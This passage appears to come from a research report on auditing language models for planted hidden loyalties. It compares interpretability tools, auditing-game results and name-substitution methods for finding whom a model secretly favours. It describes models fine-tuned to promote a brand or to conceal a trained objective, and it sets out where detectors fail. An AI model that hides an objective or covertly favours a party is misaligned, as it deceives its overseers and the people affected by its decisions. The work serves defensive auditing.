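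The best false-alarm figure for these descriptions comes from tests for a different hidden belief, the model's belief that it is being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of their descriptions referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. A detector for favouritism might similarly flag any conversation about conflicts of interest, and such conversations are common in a procurement office.

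### Rare names and familiar substitutes

Once one of these tools indicates that a model is favouring somebody, the auditor will want to know whom. The tools differ in how well they could supply an unfamiliar name:

| Tool | Output | Does it start with the suspect model's knowledge? | Evidence on unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Ranked single tokens | Yes, it uses the suspect's own activations and output vocabulary | Shows at most a fragment of a long name in its basic form |
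| Activation oracle | Answer to a question | No, it is built from the original model | Tests supply the name and ask for facts about the person |
| Natural language autoencoder | Free description | Yes, if it starts as a copy of the suspect | Sometimes named an invented study |

Gurnee and colleagues also describe extensions of their lens to longer words and phrases.

The oracles' test with invented people resembles an audit in reverse. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 fictional people, covering attributes such as a favourite food or board game. They then gave the fine-tuned model only a name and asked the oracle for the attributes. The oracle answered about 14% of the questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80% when asked directly. An auditor would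 start with the behaviour and need the oracle to produce a name such as "Anna Schmidt", whereas the answers in this test were familiar words such as "pizza".

Nothing in an oracle's design prevents it from naming Schmidt. It is a language model that can write any string, and it is partly trained to reproduce words from the surrounding text. But an oracle built from the original model has never learned about Schmidt, so the activation would have to carry enough information to spell out her name. If the activation carries only "a senior procurement official in the region", the oracle may instead name someone who appeared in its training data.

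An autoencoder that starts as a copy of the suspect model has an advantage because the copy has learned whatever the attacker taught the suspect. The auditing-game model had learned about its objective from documents describing an invented University of Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named this study, even though its own training text never mentioned it and the suspect model had learned to hide its objective. This is the strongest evidence so far that such a tool can name something fictional. But "Oxford" and "reward model" are familiar words, and a surname that appears only a few times in the attacker's text would probably be harder to name.

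The same tool often replaces specifics with plausible alternatives. Its description of a passage about Korean historical records included the claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes are more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims are more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. An auditor who reads that a model favours a well-known minister should therefore trust the claim that it favours an official more than the minister's name.

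Repeated sampling helps with random errors. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but the rule gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases. The secret words were also common, and repeated sampling cannot correct an oracle that consistently substitutes one name for another. If an oracle writes the famous minister's name instead of Schmidt's in 90% of its samples, the wrong name will pass the same rule 93% of the time.

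The auditor can also use the autoencoder to compare candidate names, by putting each one into its description and seeing which lets *R* rebuild the activation most accurately. In the researchers' tests, deleting true claims from descriptions made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. An auditor would probably have to average over many activations, and would need to get Schmidt's name from another source before testing it.

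### Auditing with almost no information

In the experiments so far, researchers used tools on flaws they understood in advance. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors who began with almost no information. In each of six rounds, one team trained a normal model and a similar one with an unwanted behaviour. The other team tried to work out which model had the unwanted behaviour and what it was, with hints if needed.

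In one round, the trained behaviour was close to a secret loyalty. The first team fine-tuned a small Gemma model to promote Tide, a detergent brand, when users asked about laundry. Once the auditors had hints about the context, they found the behaviour by chatting with the models, one of which invented companies with names based on Tide. They also examined the models' attention patterns and found that emojis could trigger promotions. Probes, gradient methods and crosscoders gave no useful result. Tide is famous, so a person reading the answers could recognize it at once, whereas an invented firm called Halden Freight would look like one more company the model had made up.

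In a round with image classifiers, the auditors made small changes to the images and measured how badly each model did. Without hints, they identified the tampered model in 82% of cases, and with a hint about the affected class of images, they were always right. But they could not reconstruct the trigger, a small red triangle. An audit for loyalty could likewise establish that something is wrong with a model without finding out what it is. These auditors also had an easier task than most, because they knew that one model in each pair had the unwanted behaviour and could compare the two.

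Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditors need some hint about the unwanted behaviour to audit a language model effectively, and can then follow up that hint with standard methods. A general alarm for favouritism or concealment could provide the hint if it also indicates the kind of task in which the behaviour occurs.

### From an alarm to a beneficiary

Suppose a detector shows unexplained favouritism when a model evaluates a tender whose file names 40 people and firms, none of which the auditor recognises. The auditor can replace half of the names with invented ones and run the model again. If the favouritism disappears, at least one of the replaced names was necessary for it. If it persists, the unreplaced half contains everything the model needed. By repeatedly halving the remaining names, the auditor can find a single responsible name among 40 in six rounds, each with enough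 runs to average out noise. Unlike an ordinary substitution test, this doesn't require a list of candidates drawn up in advance, because the file supplies the names.

The loyalty may depend on a connection between names. If the model favours the firm only because it belongs to Schmidt's brother, replacing either name could remove the effect. The favouritism might then disappear whichever half of the names the auditor replaces, which would suggest that the model is using a link between the halves. The auditor can then replace smaller groups of names, and can separate Schmidt from her post by changing who holds it.

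This works only if the model recognizes its principal from something in the file. If it knows the finance minister as "Larkspur" and has learned only what Larkspur wants, replacing her name will have no effect. The auditor can then collect the outcomes the model favours and look for someone who gains from all of them. If there are 10,000 plausible beneficiaries and each outcome helps 1% of them, one favoured outcome leaves about 100 candidates. Two independent outcomes leave an average of one by coincidence, and three leave an average of 0.01, so anyone who gains from all three deserves investigation. Real interests overlap, since most shipping companies would benefit from both a lower shipping tax and lower port fees, so the auditor should look for outcomes that rarely benefit the same party.

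Identifying the principal may require evidence from outside the model. If a model favours a company called Halden Freight but never learned who owns it, no probe can extract the owner's identity, but a company register or a bank might supply it. Even then, the owner may not be the attacker, because someone could plant a loyalty to a rival's firm to incriminate the rival.

An auditor can act on a well-supported alarm without knowing the beneficiary's name. A developer who sees the same unexplained favouritism across many tenders, but not in a clean comparison model, can withhold the model and search its training data for the favoured outcomes.
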